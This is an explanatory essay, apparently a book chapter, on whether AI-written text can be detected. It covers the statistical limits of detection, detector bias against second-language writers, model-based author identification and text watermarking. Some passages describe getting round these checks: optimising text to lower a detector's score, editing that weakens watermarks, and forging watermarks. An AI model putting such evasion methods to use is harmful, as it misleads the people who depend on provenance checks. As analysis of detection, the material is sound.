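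Any distance below 0.03 counts as no editing, and any distance above 0.15 counts as complete editing. A distance of 0.06 gives a degree of 0.25. Calculating the degree requires the original draft, which readers of the finished text rarely have. The degree would also be the same if the writer had made those changes without AI, so it can't be used to determine who did the editing.

On several collections of AI-edited text, SnapJudge's scores tended to rise with the degree of AI editing, with a rank correlation of 0.649 (1 would be perfect agreement). Huang and colleagues conclude that users can set the detector's cut-off according to how much AI editing they're willing to accept. This is reasonable, but it leaves users to decide how much is acceptable because the detector's developers couldn't decide that for them.

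People who think naturalness comes in degrees can reply that some uses don't need a cut-off for whole texts. If a record shows the source of each word, a linguist can count just the words that people chose. Someone who trains a model could give a text less weight as its AI share rises, instead of excluding it. These methods avoid treating two similar texts very differently because one falls just below a cut-off and the other just above it. But the linguist still needs a rule for words that a chatbot suggested and a person approved, and the trainer has to choose how quickly the weight falls.

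A filter must either let a message through or stop it, and a dataset published as "human-written" must either include a text or leave it out. The dataset's makers can at least state what they measured and where they set the cut-off, and keep the records so that other researchers can choose a different one.

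## Why the words alone cannot show who wrote them

If a person and a model could each have written the same text, as with the message about Thursday's meeting, the words can't prove which one did, even when only one of them wrote all of it.

The words can still be evidence of who wrote them, even though they can't make us certain. If models write a certain sentence a thousand times as often as people do, a reader who finds it has good reason to suspect a model. The overlap between what people and models write therefore limits how accurate a detector can be, and this limit has an exact formula.

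### The smallest possible error

Schnell derives the limit for an imaginary detector that has every advantage. It knows the probability $P_H(x)$ that a human source produces the text $x$, and the probability $P_A(x)$ that an AI source does. The two sources are equally likely beforehand. The detector's best strategy is to name whichever source gives the text the higher probability, so it's wrong whenever the less probable source wrote the text. Adding up these cases over all possible texts gives its average error:

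$$R_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \min\{P_H(x), P_A(x)\}.$$

The smaller of two numbers $a$ and $b$ equals $\frac{1}{2}(a + b - |a-b|)$, and each source's probabilities add up to 1. The sum therefore equals $1 - \mathrm{TV}$, where

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P_H(x) - P_A(x)|$$

is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two sources write identically and 1 if they never produce the same text. The smallest possible error is then

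$$R_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV}).$$

Suppose there are only three ways to answer an invitation.

| Reply | Probability if a person writes it | Probability if AI writes it | Smaller of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "ok" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "Sounds good" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "I'd be delighted to come" | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The distance is the sum of the last column, 0.5, so even the best possible detector is wrong 25% of the time. "Sounds good" is not evidence for either source, because both write it equally often. AI is six times as likely as a human to write "I'd be delighted to come", so a reader who began with even odds should put the chance of AI at 6/7 (about 86%). A detector that skipped "Sounds good" would still classify 70% of replies, and would get one in seven of those wrong.

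The detector's designer can trade one kind of error for the other. If the detector flags only "I'd be delighted to come", it wrongly flags 10% of human replies and misses 40% of AI replies. If it also flags "Sounds good", it wrongly flags 40% and misses 10%. The two rates add up to 50% either way, and no detector can get their sum below $1 - \mathrm{TV}$. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, point out that this limit is demanding for plagiarism checks. A detector that catches more than 90% of AI text while flagging fewer than 1% of human texts needs $\mathrm{TV}$ above 0.89.

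Zero error requires a distance of 1, which means the model could never produce any text a person might write. Few people would claim this about ordinary prose.

### What a flag means when AI text is rare

The probability that a flagged text came from AI also depends on how common AI text is in the collection. Let $a$ be the share of AI texts. By Bayes' rule, the odds that AI wrote the text $x$ are

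$$\frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{P_A(x)}{P_H(x)}.$$

If AI writes only 1% of replies, the odds that it wrote "I'd be delighted to come" are 6 to 99, or about a 6% chance, compared with 86% if it writes half of them.

Schnell considers a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and clears 95% of human ones. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays and 1% are AI-written. The detector flags 95 of the 100 AI essays and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only 95 of its 590 flags, or about 16%, are right. If half the essays are AI-written, it flags 4,750 AI essays and 250 human ones, and 95% of its flags are right.

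An instructor who sees "98% AI-generated" can't assume the essay has a 98% chance of being written by AI. Schnell notes that the number might be the share of sentences that look AI-written, a rank within some reference collection, or a raw score that the software has rescaled to look like a probability. Even if the developers intended it as a probability, they must have assumed that some share of essays are AI-written, and that share may be far from the one in this instructor's class.

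### Closer distributions and longer texts

In 2023 two groups of researchers seemed to reach opposite conclusions about whether detection could last. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that it would get harder as models improved. They measured a detector by its AUROC, which is the chance that it gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They proved that for any detector

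$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}.$$

If the total variation distance between human and machine text is 0.1, no detector can achieve an AUROC above 0.595. The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that better models write more like people. Sadasivan and colleagues call this an assumption, and their evidence for it is thin. In one test, small networks learned artificial sequences of three tokens. In the other, the researchers compared four sizes of GPT-2 with web text after replacing every token with one of five labels. Larger models came closer to the original text in both tests, but neither used a modern chat model. Developers also train chat models to answer in a preferred style, which could increase the distance again.

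Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that readers often have more than one text to judge from. A social media account, for instance, may have hundreds of posts. According to the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), their objection is that the pessimistic result does not account for how many texts are available and how long they are.

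In the invitation example, the best detector's error falls quickly if the same source independently writes several replies, as shown below.

| Replies from the same source | Smallest possible error |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 17.5% |
| 5 | 6.5% |
| 10 | 1.6% |

Chakraborty and colleagues show that enough independent texts will make detection as accurate as desired, as long as the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text isn't zero. They estimate that the number of texts required grows roughly as $1/\mathrm{TV}^2$, so if a new model halves the distance, a detector needs about four times as many texts.

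They also tested the idea on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs. A simple classifier based on word counts had an AUROC of 73% with one text and 97% with two from the same source. This jump is suspiciously large, because if the classifier's scores followed bell curves, a second equally informative text would raise the AUROC to only about 81%. Something else may have helped, such as the same passages appearing in both training and test pairs. The general trend is more believable, since several existing detectors also improved on longer texts, from around 50% to around 90%.

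The two results are compatible because Sadasivan and colleagues examine what happens to one text as the distance shrinks, while Chakraborty and colleagues examine what more text can do while some distance remains. Which result matters depends on whether more text is available. Someone investigating a suspected bot can collect more posts, but a teacher with one essay can't make it longer. Splitting the essay into fifty sentences doesn't produce fifty independent texts, because the sentences share a topic and a style. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that more texts are needed when they are dependent in this way.

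The teacher can, however, get new evidence by asking questions. Schnell compares this to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging written messages and can base each question on the previous answers. A teacher could ask why the student chose an example, or how the argument would change under a different assumption. Good answers show that the student understands the essay, though not necessarily that the student wrote it.

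### Different groups of human writers

The formula assumes one human source and one AI source, but there are many of each. People don't all write alike, and a model's style changes with its version, instructions and settings. A detector can separate one group's writing from one model's almost perfectly and still do badly on another group's.

Suppose some people learned English from formal textbooks and answer invitations with "ok" 20% of the time, "Sounds good" 30% of the time and "I'd be delighted to come" 50% of the time. A detector that flags only the last of these replies would flag 50% of this group's messages, compared with 10% for the original group. Retraining it on their writing would hardly help, because the distance between this group and the AI is only 0.1. Even the best possible detector would be wrong 45% of the time on a single reply.

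In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. According to the published figures, which Schnell quotes, the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the essays, and 89 were flagged by at least one. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%, so the detectors classed more of the essays as human-written after an AI system had edited them.

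The detectors flagged about 5% of the comparison group, 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Those writers differed in age from the TOEFL writers and had different tasks, so the gap alone doesn't prove that second-language writing was the cause. The rewriting experiments are better evidence because they compare versions of the same essays. Liang and colleagues also had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, and the average flag rate rose to about 57%. The rate fell when ChatGPT edited the TOEFL essays, so AI editing by itself can't explain the changes.

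Low perplexity probably explains why detectors flagged essays by people writing in a second language. Many detectors at the time treated predictable text as a sign of AI, and these writers often use common words and familiar constructions. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the rest. A filter that rejects surprising text would make the opposite mistake and exclude writing such as Yang's tweets in African American English.

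Detectors don't have to be unfair to second-language writers. Schnell also describes work by Jiang and colleagues (2024), who built detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a test for admission to postgraduate study. These detectors separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly, and the researchers found no evidence of bias against non-native writers. They had trained the detectors on essays from the same exam, whereas Liang and colleagues took general-purpose detectors and applied them to essays from elsewhere. A school that buys a detector should therefore ask how it performs on writing by students like its own. (The detectors of 2023, many of them built on GPT-2, are now mainly of historical interest.)

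### How accurate detectors are in 2026

The best detectors are now very accurate on ordinary English prose. *Frontier models need only one text* (November 2026) compared the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 with general-purpose models on more than 36,000 documents, including news, essays and fiction. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, given only a prompt and no special training as a detector, caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts, the same share as Pangram. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram flagged none as AI-written and Gemini flagged one.

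If 1% of essays are AI-written, and a detector catches 97% of them and wrongly flags 0.01% of human essays, about 99% of its flags are correct, compared with 16% in Schnell's example. But errors this rare are hard to measure. Even a detector that makes no mistakes on 9,687 texts could have a true error rate of up to about 0.03%. One of the researchers also works at the company that makes Pangram, so the study isn't an independent test of Pangram.

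Gemini's rate was higher on newer text, where it flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had classed as human. Nobody knows for certain who wrote those articles, so some of the flags may be right. If they were all mistakes, and Gemini wrongly flagged human-written essays at the same rate, only about two-thirds of its flags on essays would be right when 1% of essays are AI-written.

Specialised text can be much harder for detectors to classify. Huang and colleagues tested detectors on passages from scientific papers that use a lot of mathematics. The table shows how often the detectors caught passages written by five leading models. Except where noted, they set the cut-off so that a detector would flag 0.1% of human passages.

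| Detector | AI prose caught | AI proofs caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Pangram 4, using its own labels | 69.4% | 32.4% |
| Pangram 4, using the researchers' cut-off | 87.1% | 65.6% |
| A text detector trained on such papers | 92.0% | 87.7% |
| SnapJudge, trained on images of such papers | 92.8% | 91.8% |

Pangram's makers excluded mathematical prompts from their own evaluation, so these results don't contradict their claim to catch over 99% of AI text. The third row gives a rough estimate, because Huang and colleagues set its cut-off and tested it on the same 3,000 human passages. Still, a detector trained on the right kind of text did well even on proofs, where writers have little choice of words.

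Ren and colleagues report that detectors can separate human from AI writing almost perfectly, even from a single sentence, when the training and test texts come from the same source. Detectors run into problems when the test texts differ from the training texts, as in Pangram's early results on GPT 5.4.

The low false-positive figures also apply only to English. *Frontier models need only one text* left other languages out of that count because some of the supposedly human texts might have been machine translations. A school in Kazakhstan can't rely on the English figures, since one detector in Ozaman's tests flagged most of the human passages in Kazakh.

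Older summary scores such as AUROC can make a detector look better than it would be in practice. Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024), in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, tested seven published detectors on tasks such as answering questions and writing reviews, some of them also in Spanish, French and Chinese. When the researchers allowed the detectors to flag 1% of human texts, some caught no AI text in certain settings. One detector with an AUROC of 0.89 caught less than 20%. The share of AI text a detector catches at a stated false-positive rate is therefore more useful to a buyer.

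The recent results are also evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Sadasivan and colleagues. A detector's two error rates must add up to at least $1 - \mathrm{TV}$, where TV is the total variation distance between the AI and human texts, so measured error rates give a minimum for that distance. If a detector misses 3% of AI texts and wrongly flags 0.01% of human ones, the distance between those two collections is at least about 0.97. Models had become far more capable by 2026, but their ordinary prose was still easy to distinguish from the human writing in these collections.

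### Models that name the author

A text may contain enough evidence to identify the person who wrote it. In the same November 2026 study, researchers gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, other writing samples or list of candidates. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named the right person for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had been public, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

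The reviews came from 3,342 people. If each was equally likely beforehand to have written a given review, the odds that a particular person wrote it would reach even only if that person was more than 3,000 times as likely as the others, on average, to use those words. The model also didn't have the list of names.

This works only when the model has probably seen a lot of the person's writing. Fable 5.2 identified the accounts behind 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the relevant forum over the previous year, but only 2% of comments by those with none. It identified who wrote 4% of stories by people without a profile on Goodreads, a book-review site. It also did better on longer stories, with 14% correct for those under 500 words and 43% for those over 4,000, though each group had only about 30 stories.

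Some of the evidence of who wrote a text is its subject matter rather than its style. Researchers often cite their own papers when they review someone else's. In a separate set of published reviews, Fable 5.2 correctly identified the reviewer 80% of the time when the reviewer had cited their own work and 17% of the time otherwise. To test how much the topic alone reveals, the researchers gave another model, Claude Opus 5.5, five keywords for each of 34 recent papers and asked it to name two people who work on the problem. It named an author for 12% of the papers. It did so for 53% when given the title and abstract, and for 76% when given the full text and asked to name an author.

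When Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of at least 25%, its answer was right 87% of the time. So a person who has published a lot online can't rely on staying anonymous by leaving their name off a text.

A text can point strongly to someone who didn't write it. The researchers had Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of several hundred Reddit users, given only the username and forum, and then asked it who had written them. For 45% of the 166 users it both claimed to know well and could identify from real comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the user. These imitations might not fool someone who knows the user, but a filter that relied on the model's answer would accept them as the user's own writing.

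### Detectors as stand-ins for authorship

The literal authorship test gives an optimiser nothing to aim for, but a detector does, since some candidates score better than others. A researcher could discard every candidate that the detector flags, or have the program look for the text $x$ that maximises

$$f(x) - \lambda D(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is again the text's effect on a model, $D(x)$ is the detector's AI score, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily to penalise a high score. Someone training a language model could subtract the same penalty from its reward.

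A detector is reasonable as a rough filter. If nobody has tried to beat it, its error rates on ordinary text are a fair guide to how much machine text it will miss. For example, someone collecting recent web pages could use a detector to remove most of the AI-written ones, as long as they check that it isn't also removing pages by people writing in a second language.

The error rates stop being a good guide once a program selects texts by their scores. Suppose a detector misses 3% of AI texts and a program writes 100 candidates. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one candidate gets through is

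$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 95\%.$$

Candidates from one model on one subject tend to resemble each other, so the true chance is probably lower. But a program that learns from the scores can do much better than one that picks only from a fixed batch. Ren and colleagues found that Pangram detected 96.0% of ordinary AI-written abstracts but only 27.0% of those that a program had optimised to evade it.

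A detector may also be poor at rejecting gibberish. It is trained to separate human prose from chatbot prose, and the "Bee Squeak" string resembles neither. A detector that uses low perplexity as a sign of AI might classify the string as human, because its words are unpredictable. A researcher who wants readable text would need another check.

Retraining the detector on the optimised texts helps until someone optimises against the new version. Ren and colleagues propose adapting the detector after the new texts have arrived. Their method takes texts known to be human and a large unlabelled batch of new ones, then looks for a classifier that accepts the known human texts but as few of the new ones as possible. If many of the new texts came from the same model or editing program, they tend to share features that are rare in the human collection. The method caught 93.3% of the optimised abstracts,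 though Ren and colleagues warn that it may stop working if human and AI writing converge.

The method needs many texts with similar origins, so it doesn't help a teacher with one suspicious essay. It suits a researcher running an optimiser, who can generate as many texts as needed but already knows that the program wrote them. The researcher uses the detector to keep the texts close to human writing, and even a perfect score wouldn't make a person their author. If a program revises its own draft until the AI score falls from 98% to 2%, it has still written both versions.

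## What watermarks in AI text can and cannot show

Detectors such as Pangram look for patterns that happen to be common in models' text, such as overused words. A watermark is a pattern that a company deliberately adds to its model's text. Readers can't see it, but someone with the right secret key can test for it. Finding a watermark is good evidence that a particular company's model helped produce a text, but finding none is only weak evidence that a person wrote it.

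### How a key steers the choice of words

A model often has several good options for its next word. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could easily be "overcast" or "grey", and a random number normally settles the choice. A watermark replaces that random number with a calculated one:

1. The model gives each possible next word a probability, as usual.
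2. A program combines the secret key with the last few words of the text and calculates a number from them. The result looks random, but the same key and the same words always give the same number.
3. That number determines which of the likely words comes next.
4. The program repeats the calculation for the following word, using the new last few words.

Someone with the key can test a text later, without the model or the prompt, by repeating the calculations and counting how often the words agree with them. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are just as unpredictable to the players, but someone who knows pi could tell from a record of the game where the moves came from.

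The watermark consists only of a pattern of word choices, so it survives copying, even by hand. If an employee retypes a long message from a chatbot, the new copy still contains the watermark.

### Counting green words

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed a scheme that is easy to work through by hand in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each word, a program uses the key and the preceding text to choose a random-looking set of "green" words, then makes the model somewhat more likely to use one of them. All other words are "red". Because the set depends on the preceding text, a word can be green in one place and red in another.

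Suppose half of all words are green each time. People who write without the key have no idea which ones, so about half of their words will be green by chance. If a text has $T$ tokens and $G$ of them are green, the tester can calculate a score that Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, also use:

$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}.$$

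The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give on average. The bottom is the typical size of chance variation. Suppose 65% of the tokens the model chooses are green.

| Text | Tokens | Green tokens on average | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by a person | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Written by the model | 200 | 130 | 4.2 |
| Half by each | 200 | 115 | 2.1 |
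| Written by the model | 50 | 32.5 | 2.1 |
| Half by each | 800 | 460 | 4.2 |

A human text would score 4.2 or more about once in 90,000 times, and 2.1 or more about once in 60. With a cut-off that wrongly flags 1% of human texts, the test will catch about 98% of the model's 200-token texts. It will catch only about 40% of the model's 50-token texts, and about the same share of 200-token texts that are half human-written.

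If the model chose a share $f$ of the tokens, and a share $g$ of those are green, the average score is

$$2f\left(g - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\sqrt{T}.$$

Halving the share of a text that the model wrote lowers the average watermark score as much as cutting the text to a quarter of its length. A score of 2.1 could come from a short text written entirely by the model or a longer one that a person partly wrote.

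The tester can also look at the share of green tokens, which averages 65% in the short text and 57.5% in the mixed one. But in a text of 50 tokens, this share varies by about seven percentage points by chance. A text written wholly by the model could also be 57.5% green if the subject left the model less freedom in choosing tokens.

A big advantage of watermark tests over ordinary detectors is that their false-positive rate barely depends on how a person writes. A common word is no more likely to be green than a rare one, so the simple vocabulary that led older detectors to flag second-language writers doesn't raise the score. (A text that repeats phrases can get a misleading score unless the tester counts each repeated phrase only once.) But people writing in a second language may be especially likely to have a model translate or rewrite their work, and the test may then correctly find a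 watermark in a text whose ideas are entirely their own.

### SynthID-Text

Making green words more likely can change how often a model uses each word overall. Claude's watermark adapts SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that avoids this by choosing words in a tournament. In each match, the program draws two candidate words according to the model's usual probabilities. If only one is green, it wins. Otherwise the program picks one at random.

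Feng and colleagues give a formula for the effect of one round. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of word $x$ before the round, let $g(x)$ be 1 if the word is green and 0 if it's red, and let $q$ be the total probability of all the green words. The new probability is

$$p_{\text{new}}(x) = \bigl(1 + g(x) - q\bigr)\,p(x).$$

Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%. Each word is equally likely to be green or red, so there are four equally likely cases.

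| Green words | New probability of "overcast" | New probability of "grey" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 60% | 40% |
| Only "overcast" | 84% | 16% |
| Only "grey" | 36% | 64% |
| Neither | 60% | 40% |

Across the four cases, the model still chooses "overcast" 60% of the time on average and "grey" 40%, so its overall word frequencies don't change. But the chosen word is green 62% of the time, which someone with the key can detect. Further rounds with new sets of green words add more evidence. One round can at most double a word's probability, so the watermark won't make the model use a word it would almost never have chosen otherwise.

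The watermark is weak where only one word is right. Anthropic's example is the title of Isaac Newton's *Principia Mathematica*. If the model gives "Mathematica" a probability of 99% and some other word 1%, the chosen word will be green only 50.5% of the time after one round. With a single round per word, a text would need about 310 choices like "overcast" or "grey" to reach an average score of 4.2, but about 184,000 choices like "Mathematica". Mathematics, computer code and factual lists therefore carry weaker watermarks than essays.

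To test whether the watermarking method made answers worse, Google DeepMind used it for some of the traffic to Gemini, its chatbot. According to Anthropic, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference, and people who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

### The EU marking duty and the companies' watermarks

Most of the recent watermarks exist because Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, with exceptions for light editing. This requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December. The law firm Paul, Weiss gives 2 February 2027 as the date for making the detection of different watermarks interoperable.

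The law requires marking methods to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", but it doesn't prescribe a single watermark, as the news site Silicon Canals points out. Desmarais (2026), in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*, notes that the law also sets no measurable threshold. A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The Code doesn't require watermarks in text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words).

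Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*, so it started before the duty applied. It also released the method for other developers to use with their own models, as Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* describes.

Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026 and applies it worldwide because the company has no lasting way to limit it to Europe. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models that support the watermark, including several from before August. Six of the older models may not carry it reliably under some developer settings. The watermark contains no information about the user or the conversation.

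OpenAI was slower to adopt a watermark. In 2024 it decided against watermarking ChatGPT's text, after a survey in which almost 30% of users said they would use the service less if it did. On 5 October 2026 it announced a watermark called textGrain for ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, but only in the EU. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026) reports that developers who build on OpenAI's models can switch it on anywhere in the world, but that it is off by default.

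In textGrain, developers set how much of the model's freedom to choose between words the watermark may use. A higher setting makes the watermark easier to detect but leaves less variety in the model's answers.

OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations. In the company's tests, a detector with a cut-off meant to flag 1% of unwatermarked passages found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token answers on subjects such as psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did much worse on mathematics. Lupa.cz's *Nevymahatelné nařízení EU*, a Czech news report, gives detection rates of 42% to 69% for unedited text in European languages other than English.

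As with other detectors, many flags will be wrong if watermarked text is rare. If 1% of passages carry the watermark, and the test catches 80% of them but also flags 1% of the passages without it, fewer than half of its flags will be right. A stricter cut-off would reduce the false flags but miss more of the watermarked text.

These figures come from OpenAI itself. Desmarais spoke to two researchers outside the company who had just gained access to the system and hadn't begun to evaluate it. OpenAI also reports that textGrain matched or beat SynthID-Text, but nobody has independently confirmed this.

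### Proofreading, translation and brief messages

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude only to clean up, translate or format their own press releases could add an AI signature to them. The warning is right about translation, where Claude chooses every word, but light proofreading is less of a concern. Anthropic explains that the watermark applies only to words Claude chooses, so a few corrections may leave too little to detect.

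A model that corrects the grammar of someone's press release can output the whole text and leave a watermark in only a few words of it, probably for the same reason as with "Mathematica". The model will nearly always repeat the person's next word, so that word has a probability close to 100% and the key has almost no influence on which word the model picks.

The watermark therefore depends mostly on who chose the words. In the discussion of mixed authorship, the essay that a person wrote and a model translated should have a strong watermark. An essay that a person wrote from a model's outline should have none, although the model supplied the main ideas. Anthropic acknowledges that a watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly says a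 watermark may reveal that its system was involved in a passage but can't measure what a person contributed.

The score alone does not show what share of the words the model chose. The formula for the average score contains the product $f(g - \frac{1}{2})$, where $f$ is the model's share and $g$ is the fraction of its words that are green, which is higher when the model can choose more freely. If the model chose half the words and 65% of its words are green, the product is 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. If it chose all the words but had less freedom, so that 57.5% are green, the product is 1 × 0.075 = 0.075. A tester who knew how much freedom the model had could tell these cases apart in a long text, but that freedom depends on the prompt and the subject, and the tester may know neither.

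The test is nearly useless for short messages. "The meeting has moved to Thursday, please confirm" has about nine tokens. Even if 65% of a model's tokens are green, the average score is 0.9, which human text reaches almost one time in five. A reader couldn't use a watermark to tell which of the three offices let a model write the message.

### Finding the model's words in a mixed text

A teacher who finds a watermark in an essay can learn little from individual words about which sentences came from the model. Suppose a person and a model each chose half the words, and 65% of the model's words are green, compared with 50% of the person's. A green word then has a 57% chance of being the model's, while a random word has a 50% chance. An unbroken passage from the model is easier to identify because the tester can score it separately. If the passage is 100 tokens long, its score will average 3.0.

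Blanchet, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts*, worked out when the task is possible for words scattered through a text. They studied a watermarking scheme that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022, and compared three goals:

- The easiest goal, detection, is to tell whether any watermark survives in the text.
- Discovery means finding some of the words that carry it, with hardly any false finds.
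- Classification means sorting almost every word correctly into those that carry it and those that don't.

Their results describe what happens as a text of $n$ tokens gets longer. The share of tokens that still carry the watermark shrinks like $n^{-p}$. The chance that the model picks something other than its favourite word shrinks like $n^{-q}$, and the number of rarer words it might realistically use grows like $n^{\alpha}$. Apart from borderline cases, detection is possible exactly when

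$$\max\{p + q,\; 2p + q - \alpha\} < 1,$$

while discovery is possible exactly when

$$p < \alpha \quad \text{and} \quad p + q < 1.$$

If $p = 0.5$, $q = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, about 100 tokens in a text of 10,000 still carry the watermark. Detection is possible because the two quantities in the first condition are 0.7 and 0.9, but discovery is not, because $p$ is larger than $\alpha$. The teacher could be confident that a model had contributed to such a text but couldn't identify any particular word as the model's.

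Classification is impossible for all values of $p$, $q$ and $\alpha$. Finding almost all of the watermarked words means including those with weak evidence, and too many unwatermarked words have similar scores. This result covers only methods that classify each word by its own score. A method that also uses the neighbouring words could do better when the model's contribution comes in blocks, as when someone pastes in a paragraph.

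Even locating every surviving part of a watermark wouldn't show exactly which words a person wrote and which a model wrote. The number the watermark assigns to each word depends on the words before it. If a person replaces one word in a model's sentence, the next few words may no longer match the key, even though the model chose them.

### When a test finds no watermark

Because of the same dependence, ordinary editing weakens a watermark. Suppose each number depends on the previous four words, and an editor changes one word in ten at random. A word still provides evidence only if it and the four before it are unchanged. That leaves $0.9^5$, or 59%, of the words, so an average score of 4.2 falls to about 2.5. In one of OpenAI's tests, changing a tenth of the words in 400-token passages cut detection from about 92% to 66%.

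A watermark may be missing for many reasons other than human authorship. The text may be too short for a watermark to be detected, or it may come from an older model or a service that hasn't switched watermarking on. Lupa.cz points out that hundreds of open models, which people can run themselves, add no watermark. Companies also use separate keys, so Anthropic's key can't reveal a watermark from Google or OpenAI. Someone could run every company's test, but that would produce more false positives. If five independent tests each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, about 5% of human texts would fail at least one.

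Suppose a linguist uses a watermark test to filter 1,000 web pages, of which models wrote 300. Half of those 300 carry a watermark that the test can detect, and it finds 80% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the 700 human pages. The linguist removes the flagged pages, 120 by models and 7 by people. Models wrote 180 of the 873 that remain, so the filter only reduces their share from 30% to about 21%.

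Both Anthropic and OpenAI warn against treating the absence of a watermark as proof of a human author. OpenAI's tool for checking images likewise gives no definite answer when it finds no mark (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). Germani and Spitale worry that if AI text usually carries watermarks, the public will start to assume that unmarked text is genuine, which would help anyone who publishes AI text without a watermark.

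### Watermarks in text that the model didn't write

A watermark can also lead a tester to attribute a text to a model that wrote only part of it or none of it. Apart from chance, the simplest cause is quotation. If a journalist quotes a long chatbot answer to criticise it, the published article contains a real watermark. *DHMARK* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) treats such copied passages as a source of ambiguity about provenance, because the test correctly detects the passage but gives no information about the text around it.

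Deliberate changes are more worrying because a watermark that survives light editing, as companies want, also survives a small edit that reverses the meaning. If someone alters a chatbot's medical answer to recommend a dangerous dose, the test may still attribute the answer to the chatbot's maker. Germani and Spitale also cite research in which people forged watermarks, making human work appear to come from a model. A positive test is therefore weaker evidence when somebody has a motive to discredit the writer.

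Feng and colleagues designed a watermark that can reveal changes by putting two patterns into the same words with separate keys. The first pattern depends on only a little of the preceding text, so an edit disturbs it briefly, while the second depends on all of it, so an edit disturbs the pattern all the way to the end. If both patterns are strong, the text is probably intact, but if only the first is strong, someone has probably changed the text since the model wrote it.

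In their tests, this design detected altered text at a rate more than 66 percentage points higher than the best watermark with a single pattern. The tests used two small models, so it isn't clear how well the design would work in a commercial chatbot. The design also can't detect what a person contributed before the model started writing. A model's unedited translation of someone's essay and its unedited answer to a one-line prompt would both count as intact.

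### Who can run the test

The companies restrict access to their detectors. As of early December, Anthropic offered its detector to selected businesses and to groups such as regulators, news organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational organisations. OpenAI began with approved researchers and expert organisations, partly because of the risk of errors. A school might therefore be able to test an essay when the accused student can't repeat the test.

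Publishing the key would solve this problem, but Fu and colleagues explain that the information needed to check a watermark could also help people imitate or avoid it. Researchers have therefore tried to separate the ability to check a watermark from the ability to create one. In one approach, the company keeps its key secret but publishes a mathematical proof that it ran the test correctly. The student would still depend on the company to run the test, but wouldn't have to trust it to report the result honestly.

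Another approach builds a digital signature into the word choices so that anyone can check it. But a signature is a long string of digits, and changing a few words can make it unreadable. Fu and colleagues instead have the company publish a signed record containing a short code. Each word in the text counts as a vote on part of a pattern derived from the code, and the text passes if enough votes match a signed record, even if some are wrong.

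Fu and colleagues tested the design on 30 prompts per setting. It accepted at least 96.7% of the watermarked texts under each of eight kinds of editing or reuse, and none of the texts it should have rejected. Thirty texts are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, since a test with no errors in 30 attempts could still have a true error rate of about 10%. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that if anyone can calculate the votes, someone else might be able to write text that matches a record the company has already signed. The public could then check for the watermark but couldn't be sure that the company's model had produced the text.

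### Applying the authorship test

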